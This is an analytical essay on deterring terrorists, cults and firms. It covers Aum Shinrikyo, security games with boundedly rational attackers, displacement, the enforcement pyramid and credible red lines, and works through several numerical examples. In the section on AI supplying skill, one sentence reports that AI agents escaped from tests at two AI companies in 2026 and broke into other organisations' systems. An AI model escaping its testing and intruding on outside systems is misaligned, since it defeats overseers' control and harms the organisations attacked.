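Trager and Zagorcheva accept that no threat can deter a highly motivated group whose aims are completely opposed to the deterrer's. They think few such groups exist, and that for the United States only parts of al-Qaida fit the description. Their rarity is reassuring when the danger is ordinary terrorism, but less so when a single group could use a technology to kill millions. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* adds that threats brutal enough to deter members of terrorist networks would be unacceptable to Americans. This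 is a good objection to threatening terrorists' families or communities, but not to freezing a financier's assets. Threats against families or communities might also win the terrorists more support.

### How such groups decide

Analysts who model terrorist attacks usually assume that attackers are rational, choose actions for their consequences and judge the odds objectively. *In the Opponent's Shoes* (Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, 2015) reviews these models and concludes that terrorists are boundedly rational. They respond to incentives, for example by quickly switching targets when security improves. But they also reject settlements that would give them much of what they demand, perhaps because peace would break up the group. Many join more for companionship than ideology. For them, giving up the plan may mean losing their friends, which lowers S, so an offer of safety may not be enough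 without help building another life.

Emotions also affect how attackers judge the odds. Anger makes people more optimistic and more willing to take risks, while fear does the opposite. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller therefore suggest treating those who plan an attack as risk-seeking and those who carry it out as risk-averse. If they are right, a humiliating public threat could backfire by angering the planners, while a visible guard could still unnerve the person sent to carry out the attack. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence on emotions comes largely from studies of people other than attackers. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller admit that their evidence is mainly indirect and that nobody knows whether more realistic models would predict attacks better.

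### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a small group seeking weapons of mass destruction. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. The cult then used the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people in all. Much of what is known about its decisions comes from interviews with former members, some of them on death row, reported in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

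Asahara's wishes mattered more than any outside event. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Until then Asahara had taught that its members would survive a coming apocalypse, but the defeat seems to have persuaded him to cause it. About a dozen close followers carried out the killings and attacks. Each crime made it harder for them to leave, since they would have faced prosecution outside and the cult had already murdered one disillusioned member. These followers also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), so he probably overestimated the chance of success.

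Secrecy protected the cult's biological programme but also hindered it. Bleek reports that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material, presumably because investigators might have traced a purchase, and that it most likely never obtained an agent that could harm anyone. The risk of being traced may have done more to stop the programme than the threat of prison.

Fear of the police also had a large effect. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraudulently buying land, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons plants on it. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not restart the biological programme until 1992. CNAS describes the police as "remarkably lax" but says their occasional actions made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

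In March 1995 the same fear had the opposite effect. The police had linked the cult to chemical weapons and an abduction, and were preparing to raid its premises. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara learned of the likely raid on 18 March and ordered an attack on Tokyo, probably to prevent the raid by causing chaos. Followers released sarin on the subway two days later.

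Part of the difference is that in 1990 the cult could still protect itself by hiding the evidence, but by 1995 its leaders expected to be arrested whatever they did. If arrest has a value of −60 to them and is certain either way, S is −60 and the threshold rises to (40 + 60)/(40 + 60) = 1. Any chance of success then looks better than waiting. (By 1995 the cult also had a weapon that worked.) A government can't reasonably promise to leave murderers alone, so once a group reaches this point, police need to act without warning.

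Japanese police could have acted against Aum Shinrikyo much earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and police collected samples but tested them only after the subway attack. Reader (2012) explains that the police were afraid to intervene in a religious movement because doing so would have revived memories of state control before 1945.

The cult's own failures did not discourage it either, and it tried again after its first attempts harmed nobody. Asahara came to believe that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek concludes that the lack of consequences for earlier crimes emboldened the cult, and that a firm response to lesser offences may prevent worse ones. The case is consistent with that advice, but the cult was too unusual for its example to prove the advice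 right. Denial stopped the biological attacks without deterring the people behind them. It also gave the police several more years to act, but they mostly wasted that time.

### Controlling materials, access and computing

Stopping small groups has to rely mainly on denial, because a barrier can block people whatever they fear. A good barrier can even deter people who don't fear punishment, since someone who would gladly die in a successful attack may still not want to die in a failed one.

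A dangerous project usually needs something that other people control. Sellers of hazardous materials can check their customers' identities and report suspicious orders. Laboratories can restrict access to dangerous samples. Training a powerful AI system takes a great deal of computing power, and companies that rent it out can identify their customers and cut them off. These suppliers have assets and known addresses, so a government can use the threat of fines to deter them from neglecting their checks, even if it can't deter the group itself.

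Wasson and Bluesteen (2017), in *Cognitive Defense*, argue that less skilled attackers are hard to deter with threats but easy to divert. They have little to lose, so the threat of retaliation has little effect on them, but they also know little about possible targets and tend to settle for one that seems good enough. Timothy McVeigh chose the federal building he bombed in Oklahoma City in 1995 after looking through the government pages of a phone book. David Headley, who scouted targets for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, filmed one hotel because he was nearby and had an hour to spare before a movie.

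An attacker who chooses a target casually may turn away from a place that merely looks difficult. Wasson and Bluesteen suggest visible patrols, warning signs near exits so that visitors remember them, and publicity about backup systems that would limit the damage from an attack. They also suggest making information about a site's weaknesses harder to find online. The psychology behind these ideas has good experimental support, but Wasson and Bluesteen acknowledge that nobody had tested the ideas directly on attackers. Signs and patrols are cheap enough to be worth trying at a shopping centre, but a laboratory holding something that could cause a catastrophe needs barriers that can stop attackers even if they ignore the signs.

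Strong barriers can also change the method of attack. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, a study of attacks from 1970 to 2016, found that militants use suicide attacks more often, and with more success, against well-defended targets.

### Displacement

The main objection to denial is that attackers will switch to other targets or methods. When American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later found that other attacks, such as kidnappings and hostage-takings, had replaced them one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

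Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced hijacking attempts, but the effect was significant only for hijackings unrelated to terrorism. Someone who only wanted to get to Cuba would have gained little by switching to kidnapping. Successful hijackings also encouraged others to try, whereas failed ones didn't, so stopping one attempt may prevent several more.

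Later studies found less displacement. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, found that three security measures worked, in most cases without pushing attackers towards other targets or methods. *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy* found no displacement among radical environmental and animal-rights groups, and found that some government actions also reduced offences they weren't aimed at. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found that tighter security in the United States after September 2001 had not driven attackers towards American targets abroad.

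Counting attacks can miss a change in how deadly they are. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), the same three researchers found that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 to about 64 per cent after September 2001. Leaving out Iraq and Afghanistan cuts the rise from 41 percentage points to 18. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the wars there, but displacement into deadlier methods is still possible.

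START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, concluded that some defences reduce terrorism, while others displace it or have no effect. Displacement is probably worst when attackers have a close substitute. For example, hostage-takers who can't board a plane can take hostages elsewhere.

Whether a barrier that displaces attacks still reduces harm depends on what the attackers do instead. If a fraction d of the blocked attacks go elsewhere, and each does r times as much harm as the original would have, the barrier prevents a fraction 1 − dr of the harm. If every blocked attack is replaced by an equally harmful one, the barrier prevents nothing. But if half the people blocked from a catastrophic technology turn to weapons a tenth as destructive, it prevents 95 per cent of the harm. Bleek reports that Aum Shinrikyo eventually replaced its failed biological weapons with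 chemical ones. The chemical weapons killed 20 people, but a working biological weapon might have killed far more.

### When AI supplies the skill

Capable AI weakens any defence that relies on attackers being ignorant or unskilled. An attacker with an AI assistant can compare hundreds of targets, so hiding a weakness in the search results is less useful. AI also makes the skills easier to get. In the incidents Stanciuc reported, AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 broke into other organisations' systems. A small group would once have had to recruit skilled hackers to do this.

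Better odds of success also make early threats less effective. The recruit in the earlier example had a threshold of 0.06 when the plan had a 10 per cent chance of working. If AI raises that chance to 40 per cent, the threshold becomes 16/76, or 0.21, and the police have to catch more than three times as many people to deter the others.

A group that needs fewer specialists also has fewer members who might talk or who have something to lose. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, the same chance that each employee had of reporting a breach in the earlier example of the firm, the chance of a report falls from 68 per cent with 22 people to 14 per cent with three. More groups may also be able to try. If each capable group has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10 per cent with five groups to 64 per cent with 50.

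AI won't remove every obstacle that Aum Shinrikyo faced. Danzig told CNAS that biological work takes a "hands-on feel", which is hard to get from written advice, and a group still needs materials and somewhere to work. An AI company can also refuse dangerous requests, keep records and report suspicious users. A group as afraid of being traced as Aum Shinrikyo was might then avoid the best models. But nobody monitors a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, so controls on AI services protect the public only until downloadable models are good enough for the task. Controls on physical materials and laboratories will still work after that, so they are the better place to spend money now.

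## Designing one threat for targets of several kinds

A rule about who may buy a dangerous material applies to every buyer: a careful university, a firm that compares the fine with the profit, and perhaps a cult like Aum Shinrikyo. The government can't tell them apart when it writes the rule, so it has to choose one threat for all of them. A military doctrine that applies to any state crossing a red line raises the same problem. Game theorists have mainly approached this problem by asking how to place guards when nobody knows how well the attacker calculates. Scholars of regulation recommend that regulators start gently and find out what kind of target they are dealing with.

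### A defender who moves first

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a plan for using them, and an attacker studies the plan before choosing a target. The defender sets the probability that each target is guarded and draws each day's schedule at random, because an attacker could work around a fixed schedule. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) lists airports, ports and trains among the targets these games have helped protect.

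Suppose a government has one inspection team and two laboratories, and a thief wants a dangerous sample from one of them. The thief gains 10 by stealing from laboratory A or 5 by stealing from B, and loses 5 if the team is there. A theft costs the government 20 at A and 5 at B, and a failed attempt costs it nothing. If the team spends a share x of its time at A and the rest at B, the thief's two options are worth

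at A: 10(1 − x) − 5x = 10 − 15x

at B: 5x − 5(1 − x) = 10x − 5

These are equal when x is 0.60. The government would much rather the thief chose B, because it would lose 3 on average at B and 8 at A. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker makes the choice the defender prefers. The usual justification is that the defender can make that choice strictly better for the attacker by shifting its guards very slightly.

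This works against a thief who calculates perfectly. But if the team spends 61 per cent of its time at A, stealing from A is worth 0.85 to the thief and stealing from B is worth 1.10. A real thief could easily miss a difference that small and choose A.

### The logit formula

Quantal response allows for such mistakes. If an option is worth U to the attacker, the chance of choosing it is

e^(λU) / (the sum of e^(λU) over all the options)

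where e is about 2.718 and λ, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow values. When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to pick the best option, and in the limit always does. For someone who can either break a rule, which is worth U, or comply, which is worth 0, the chance of breaking it is

1 / (1 + e^(−λU))

Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of 10 if undetected and a penalty of 10 if detected, and the chance of detection is 0.6. The expected value of breaking it is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the expected value to 4 − 12 = −8.

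| Target | Breaks the rule, penalty 10 | Breaks the rule, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect calculator | never | never |
| λ = 0.5 | 27 per cent | 2 per cent |
| λ = 0.1 | 45 per cent | 31 per cent |

Doubling the penalty does not affect the perfect calculator, who was already complying, and almost stops the target with a λ of 0.5. It has much less effect on the target with a λ of 0.1, because severity barely influences people who hardly calculate. Getting that target down to 2 per cent would take a penalty of about 72, and a target with a λ of 0.01 would need one of about 655.

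Raising the penalty also changes who still breaks the rule. In a population of 60 perfect calculators, 30 targets with a λ of 0.5 and 10 with a λ of 0.1, about 13 break the rule when the penalty is 10, and roughly a third of those are from the least calculating group. When the penalty is 20, fewer than 4 break it, and 85 per cent of those are from that group. If a regulator doubles the penalty again to stop the remaining violations, it is targeting people who mostly ignored the last increase.

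Governments often assume that firms weigh gains against costs, and that a higher penalty therefore automatically deters more of them. By 2011 several countries, including Australia, had sharply raised their penalties for cartels on that assumption. In *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) questioned it and proposed a broader account of how firms think about compliance.

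The percentages in the table depend on how the modeller sets up the choice. If the target has ten harmless alternatives instead of one, the chance that someone with a λ of 0.1 breaks the rule falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, because most of their careless choices are now harmless. Doubling the penalty then cuts it to about 4 per cent. λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, so if the modeller multiplies every payoff by ten, λ has to be a tenth as large to describe the same person. The formula is better at predicting which targets a change will affect than how many violations there will be.

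### Planning without knowing the type

A government that believes the thief has a λ of 0.5 should keep its team at A about 75 per cent of the time. If it isn't sure, it can assign a probability to each type of thief before seeing what the thief does (a prior) and choose the plan with the lowest average loss. If it thinks the thief is equally likely to be a perfect calculator or to have a λ of 0.5, it should keep the team at A about 71 per cent of the time.

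Robust methods don't require the government to describe the thief's errors. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, assume that the attacker may choose any option almost as good for it as the best one, and that it will choose whichever of these hurts the defender most. The attacker may have calculated badly or misread the defender's plan, or the defender may have misjudged what the attacker wants. The method doesn't assume any one of these causes, so it suits a deterrer who can't tell them apart. In the laboratory example, if the thief may accept anything less than 1 point below the best option, the team has to spend 64 per cent of its time at A.

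Pita, John and colleagues proposed a more gradual rule, called MATCH, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012). For every mistake the attacker could make, the defender's extra loss must be no more than β times the attacker's loss from that mistake. They set β at 1. A thief who mistakenly chooses A gives up 25x − 15, and the government loses an extra 20 − 25x. Both amounts are 2.5 when x is 0.70.

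The table compares the plans by the government's average loss.

| Plan | Share of time at A | Thief calculates perfectly | Thief has λ = 0.5 | Thief makes the worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect calculator | 0.60 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| Allow choices within 1 point of the best | 0.64 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Prior, half and half | 0.71 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
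| Assume λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Assume nothing | 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The plan for a perfect calculator loses the least if the thief is one, but it saves only 1 point compared with the plan that assumes nothing, and it risks losing twice as much. The first row also relies on an indifferent thief choosing B. The plans in between lose about half a point more against a perfect calculator, but at least one point less against a careless one. Modelling the thief and bounding the loss lead to similar plans here, so experiments are needed to show which works better against real people.

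### Guards and gates

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH in an online game that simulates Los Angeles International Airport, with three guards protecting eight gates. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a guard at each gate, and chose one to attack. They received $1.50 for taking part, plus or minus 15 cents for each point they won or lost in a sample of their games. 363 people played 8,823 games.

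The experiment compared MATCH with BRQR, a plan that assumes attackers follow quantal response. Across 100 new sets of rewards and penalties, MATCH did significantly better in 42, BRQR did significantly better in 6, and there was no clear winner in the other 52. In 83 of the 100 sets, the players' choices didn't fit the distribution that quantal response predicted. BRQR puts few guards at gates that quantal response predicts attackers will avoid, so it loses heavily when many attackers go there anyway, whereas MATCH limits that loss in advance.

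Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ for 15 of the sets and ran them again to check whether BRQR had done badly only because its λ was wrong. MATCH still won 8 and drew 7, but the researchers had picked the 15 from sets that MATCH had already won, which favoured it. The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39 in the same game with the same kind of player, so a value from one situation is a poor guide to the next, even when only the payoffs change.

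A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied that the mistake was in what the model assumed people care about. Quantal response supposes that players roughly calculate expected values, multiplying each payoff by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues supposed that they just add up what they see on the screen. In their model, called SUQR, the attractiveness of a gate is

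−9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

with the penalty as a negative number. They estimated these weights from only 33 people playing 10 games. The model fitted players' choices in 51 per cent of the test sets, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters players as much as making the penalty 6.6 points worse, on a scale where penalties go no lower than −10. For a player who calculated expected values, the same increase would match a penalty about 2.7 points worse at a typical gate (one with a reward and a penalty of 5 and average coverage). The online players gave the penalty less weight, relative to the chance of a guard, than an expected-value player would. This agrees with research on crime that finds the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

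In the new experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. A plan based on SUQR, which models the attacker, beat MATCH 13 times and lost once, with 8 draws. When the researchers gave MATCH the same description of what players care about and tuned β, the SUQR plan won 5 times and lost 3, with 14 draws. Much of SUQR's advantage in the first comparison therefore came from information about what attackers pay attention to, which helps either method.

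Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against them, the SUQR plan did better than MATCH in 6 sets, worse in 3 and drew in 13, even though its weights came from online workers. It did better than a plan designed for perfect calculators in all 22 sets, significantly so in 19. The experts were more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational. They also gave the penalty more weight. For them, ten percentage points of coverage was worth only about 3 points of penalty, close to the trade-off a perfect calculator would make. This is some evidence that heavier penalties affect trained planners more than casual offenders.

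Neither experiment tested whether a threat can stop someone from attacking altogether. Every player had to choose a gate, so the guards could only push attackers from one gate to another. The results are therefore direct evidence about displacement but only indirect evidence about deterrence.

### The moderately confused opponent

In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the worst attacker for the defender was a moderately confused one. They simulated a defender who places decoys in a network of eight computers, knows the attacker's λ and plans for it as well as possible. The defender's average score was −47.3 against an attacker with a λ of 0.1, −51.2 when λ was 0.5, −49.9 when λ was 2, and about −48.9 against a near-perfect calculator.

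The same thing happens with the two laboratories. The lowest average loss the government can achieve is 2.5 against a thief who chooses at random, 4.0 when λ is 0.3, 3.4 when λ is 2, and 3.0 against a perfect calculator. If the thief chooses at random, the team can stay at A permanently, and half of all attempts will fail there. A small difference in the odds is enough to send a perfect calculator to B. A moderately confused thief notices that the team never leaves A but doesn't respond to small differences in the odds.

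The result shows that testing a plan only against a perfectly rational opponent and a madman isn't enough to ensure it's safe. Confused opponents aren't necessarily more damaging in general, though, because the damage each type does depends on the payoffs.

Rahman and colleagues also explained why plans that assume a perfectly calculating attacker do badly. Such plans tend to make several targets equally attractive to the attacker, then rely on the attacker choosing the one that is least bad for the defender. In a network of 16 machines, the standard plan left five tied and had a predicted score of −76.9. Any attacker who made small random mistakes spread attacks across all five, and the defender scored about −77.4. In general, the predicted score is too high by the difference between the best outcome among the tied targets and their average. For the laboratories, the difference is 5.5 −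 3 = 2.5.

A plan that allowed for mistakes did better than the standard plan in all 144 combinations of the defender's assumed λ and the attacker's true λ, even when the two were far apart. On the 16-machine network, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points. Under an older system for scoring the machines' vulnerabilities, the standard plan's estimated value was about 17 points too high, because the tied targets differed more in importance to the defender. A separate set of 25 tests gave gains of 46 to 175 per cent, which are hard to reconcile with margins of less than half a point on losses of about 77. The consistency of the result is better evidence than its size, as Rahman and colleagues say.

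Two other plans covered six values of λ from 0.5 to 50. One gave the values equal weight, and the other was designed for the worst of the six. The two plans were nearly identical and only slightly better than assuming that λ is 2. A defender may therefore gain most of the benefit by allowing for mistakes by the attacker, without knowing how many the attacker makes. Allowing for mistakes did slightly worse against attackers who nearly always found the best target. All these attackers were formulas rather than people, and none learned from experience.

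### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator who deals with the same firms every year can learn what type each one is, whereas a defender setting a guard schedule has to guess the attacker's type. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and move to harsher measures only when a firm doesn't respond. They drew this as a pyramid, with most of the activity at the bottom. In one version the steps, from bottom to top, are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

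The proposal grew out of Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Some managers cared only about profit, but others obeyed costly rules even when they had almost no chance of being punished. Two otherwise grim nursing homes kept looking after residents who could no longer pay. Many managers had both motives and switched between them, so a regulator who sorted firms into good and bad would often be wrong by the next visit.

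Each part of the pyramid suits a different kind of target. Persuasion takes few resources and is enough for people who are willing to comply. Starting with punishment can turn them into opponents, as when an auditor treats an honest taxpayer's mistake as fraud and the taxpayer decides to fight. Fines and prosecution are for people who weigh the consequences of breaking the rules. The top of the pyramid is for people whom neither persuasion nor penalties reliably stop. Some regulators told Braithwaite's team about nursing home owners who resented instructions so much that they let the government close their businesses. For such people, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend incapacitation, which means taking away their ability to do the harm. Closing a nursing home does this regardless of how its owner judges the odds of being punished.

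The intermediate steps also make the threat more believable. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use that power for a minor breach, and the station knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite compare such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces.

When a measure fails, the regulator also learns that the firm is more likely to be an evader. Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and 75 per cent would obey if the threat to the evaders was credible. Suppose, with invented success rates, that an inspector's visit persuades all of the first group, a tenth of the evaders and four fifths of the rest. Out of 100 firms, about 20 still break the rule, and the evaders' share has risen from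 5 to 23 per cent. If a fine then stops a fifth of the remaining evaders and nine tenths of the other firms still breaking the rule, the regulator is left with about 5 firms on which to use its harshest measure, and 71 per cent of them are evaders.

A calculating firm can exploit this by pretending to be willing to comply. It can promise to improve, negotiate over the details and save money during the delay. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to inspect more often and raise the penalties the longer the firm delays. This works for a nursing home that will still be operating next year, but in a race, six months of warnings and negotiation may give a developer enough time to finish. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking firm the regulator will meet only once, because the firm can cheat and leave.

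Regulators can also start near the top of the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and whether they were willing to comply. This inverted pyramid makes more sense for a technology that could do irreversible harm. The regulator still learns about the firm, but its mistakes while learning will probably cause needless delay instead of disaster. However, strict treatment may antagonise firms that would have cooperated.

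### Does escalation work?

Regulators have adopted the pyramid far more readily than researchers have tested it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over other banks. This fits the idea that a strong final sanction lets an agency rely on persuasion, but Ayres and Braithwaite say that the data can't show which agencies were effective. An agency that never uses its powers might have frightened everyone into compliance, or it might have given up. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, noted that substantial evidence had inspired the policy but researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole.

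In *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, Braithwaite lists later work as evidence that the approach is effective, including a review by Schell-Busey and colleagues which found that combinations of measures reduced corporate crime. This finding supports having several tools, but it doesn't show that regulators should use them in order from mild to severe.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the pyramid. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* argues that its success depends on the society, because different institutions give people different reasons to obey. Where people see the state as corrupt, a friendly first visit might look like a request for a bribe. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate interest groups. They proposed giving public interest groups a role in enforcement to keep regulators from getting too close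 to industry, but these groups have interests of their own. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appealed to inspectors partly because it justified their freedom to decide case by case. That freedom is useful if the regulator is honest and well informed, but a powerful firm can exploit it by lobbying for one more warning.

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, concedes another weakness of the pyramid, which is that it needs a severe sanction at its peak, and such sanctions are expensive and require a capable state. He later suggested that poor countries facing powerful corporations could escalate through a network of other organisations. A government trying to restrain a rival great power is in a similar position, since it has no licence to revoke and may need allies and suppliers to apply the pressure.

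### From many attackers to a few

Poaching and illegal fishing have given game theorists their best opportunity to learn how attackers behave. De Nittis and Trovò explain that poachers attack often and put little planning into each attack, so there are enough records to estimate how they choose. There are far fewer records of attacks on airports and ports. For a race between two states or three laboratories, there may be no comparable record, and every decision changes the situation for the next one.

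Even in the gates game, where researchers had thousands of choices to study, λ changed with the payoffs, and the SUQR weights changed when the number of gates rose from 8 to 24. Nguyen and colleagues re-estimated those weights from 388 choices, after which the plan's record against MATCH improved from 8 wins and 3 losses to 11 wins and 1 loss. Researchers will never have that many observations of governments deciding whether to cross the same red line. People may also misjudge probabilities in different directions in different settings. In poaching experiments reviewed by De Nittis and Trovò, players gave too little weight to low and medium chances of meeting a patrol, whereas prospect theory predicts that people overweight low ones.

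A park can also withstand some successful poaching and learn from it. Players in the poaching experiments tended to return to the kinds of places where they had succeeded and avoid those where they had failed, and the defender could use that pattern to plan the next patrols. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the defender can learn only from failed attempts and near misses.

Averages are also less useful when there are few targets. A warden who cuts the share of villagers who poach from 27 to 2 per cent has nearly solved the problem. In a race, a 2 per cent chance that each competitor will cross the red line could still be too high, because deterrence fails if even one does.

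Robust planning transfers better because it needs no record of past attacks. Suppose that the government would lose 2,000 instead of 20 from a theft at laboratory A, and everything else stays the same. The plan for a perfectly rational thief doesn't change. It still leaves A without inspectors 40 per cent of the time, because it assumes that the thief will go to B. MATCH would keep the inspectors at A 99 per cent of the time, and a plan for a thief with a λ of 0.5 would keep them there permanently. When one outcome is that much worse than the others, the government can decide where to put its inspectors without a good estimate of the thief's rationality, as long as it doesn't assume that the thief is perfectly rational.

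## Making a threat understood and believed

In a security game, the attacker knows how the defender will use its guards, but a real target has to infer a deterrer's intentions from speeches, leaks and troop movements, and may get them wrong. In 1969 President Nixon raised the alert level of some American nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing its North Vietnamese allies to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) recount in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that the Soviets eventually noticed the alert but could not tell what Nixon wanted. There is some evidence that they took it as a warning about their border conflict with China.

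### How beliefs shape what a target sees

Anyone can make a threat, so deterrers try to back theirs with costly signals, actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. A government can spend money on moving troops, or commit itself in public so that backing down would embarrass it. In a 2018 experiment, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and two colleagues tested both kinds of signal on members of the Israeli parliament. Both made a country look more determined, but how credible legislators found the signals varied a lot, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their political or military experience.

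Some of this disagreement is reasonable. Suppose a deterrer that means what it says mobilises its army 80 per cent of the time, and a bluffer does so 40 per cent of the time. A target that initially put the chance of the threat being real at 50 per cent should raise its estimate to 67 per cent when the army mobilises. A sceptic that started at 10 per cent should raise its estimate only to 18 per cent. If a real threat means certain punishment, and both back down only when they think punishment is at least 40 per cent likely, the sceptic still goes ahead. The sceptic would need three independent signals of this strength to pass that threshold, which would bring its estimate to 47 per cent.

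People also resist evidence they don't want to believe. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on how Americans interpreted costly signals of reassurance around the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who had needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Threats may work somewhat differently, but a founder convinced that regulators never act could easily dismiss a warning as posturing. In the calculation above, a sceptic who thinks bluffers mobilise just as often as serious deterrers will learn nothing from any number of mobilisations.

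Cabinets and boards don't necessarily correct these errors. In a 2025 experiment, Kertzer and three colleagues found that groups initially rated an adversary as more determined than individuals did, but changed their minds less when given new information. This is a problem for a regulator who starts at the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid and hopes to look tougher later. Such a regulator should probably describe the harsher steps at the first meeting.

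Imagining how a threat looks from the other side is a less dependable remedy for misunderstanding than it sounds. In a survey experiment in China and the United States, which Kertzer and two colleagues published in 2024, taking the other country's perspective often led people towards escalation instead of cooperation. A deterrer may do better to ask intermediaries who know the target what they think the target has understood.

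### Clear and vague red lines

A deterrer who draws an exact line also shows the target how far it can safely go. President Obama's red line in Syria covered chemical weapons, and the Syrian government went on killing people with conventional ones. A vague line makes any action near it risky, but a target that wants to go ahead can tell itself that the warning doesn't apply.

Suppose a target can take a full step towards a dangerous technology, worth 40, or a half-step, worth 15. It would lose 60 if the deterrer punished it for either, so it breaks even at a punishment risk of 0.40 for the full step and 0.20 for the half-step. The deterrer punishes half of all violations. If the line clearly falls between the two steps, the full step carries a risk of 0.50 and the half-step carries none.

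Now suppose the deterrer leaves the line vague. A cautious target thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the full step counts as a violation and a 50 per cent chance that the half-step does. An optimist puts these chances at 60 and 20 per cent.

| | Risk of full step | Risk of half-step | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line, either target | 0.50 | 0 | Takes the half-step |
| Vague line, cautious target | 0.45 | 0.25 | Holds back |
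| Vague line, optimist | 0.30 | 0.10 | Takes the full step |

With one target of each kind, the clear line leads to two half-steps and the vague line leads to one full step. The clear line is better if a full step does more than twice as much harm as a half-step, which it surely does if it could cause a catastrophe. In a race, the most optimistic competitor is the most likely to take a full step. The deterrer can make half-steps less dangerous by drawing the line well short of the real danger. But it then has to threaten to punish acts that look harmless, and such threats are harder to believe, especially in a field like AI, where people disagree about how close the danger is.

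Deterrers can also be clear about which acts they will respond to but vague about how. US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, recommended this in a 1995 paper, *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence*. Vagueness leaves the deterrer some freedom to choose a proportionate response, and a nervous target may imagine something terrible. However, an optimistic target will imagine something mild, and some experimental evidence suggests that people find precise threats more believable than vague ones. A sensible compromise is to state a minimum response and leave the maximum open.

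### When a threat stiffens resolve

A target can understand a threat perfectly and still become more determined to resist. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this provocation. In February 2016 they asked 1,761 Americans recruited online about a dispute between the United States and China over American military operations in the East China Sea. Of those who read only about the dispute, 40 per cent were willing to use force to back the American claim, compared with 64 per cent of those who also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42 to 58 per cent, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27 to 38 per cent.

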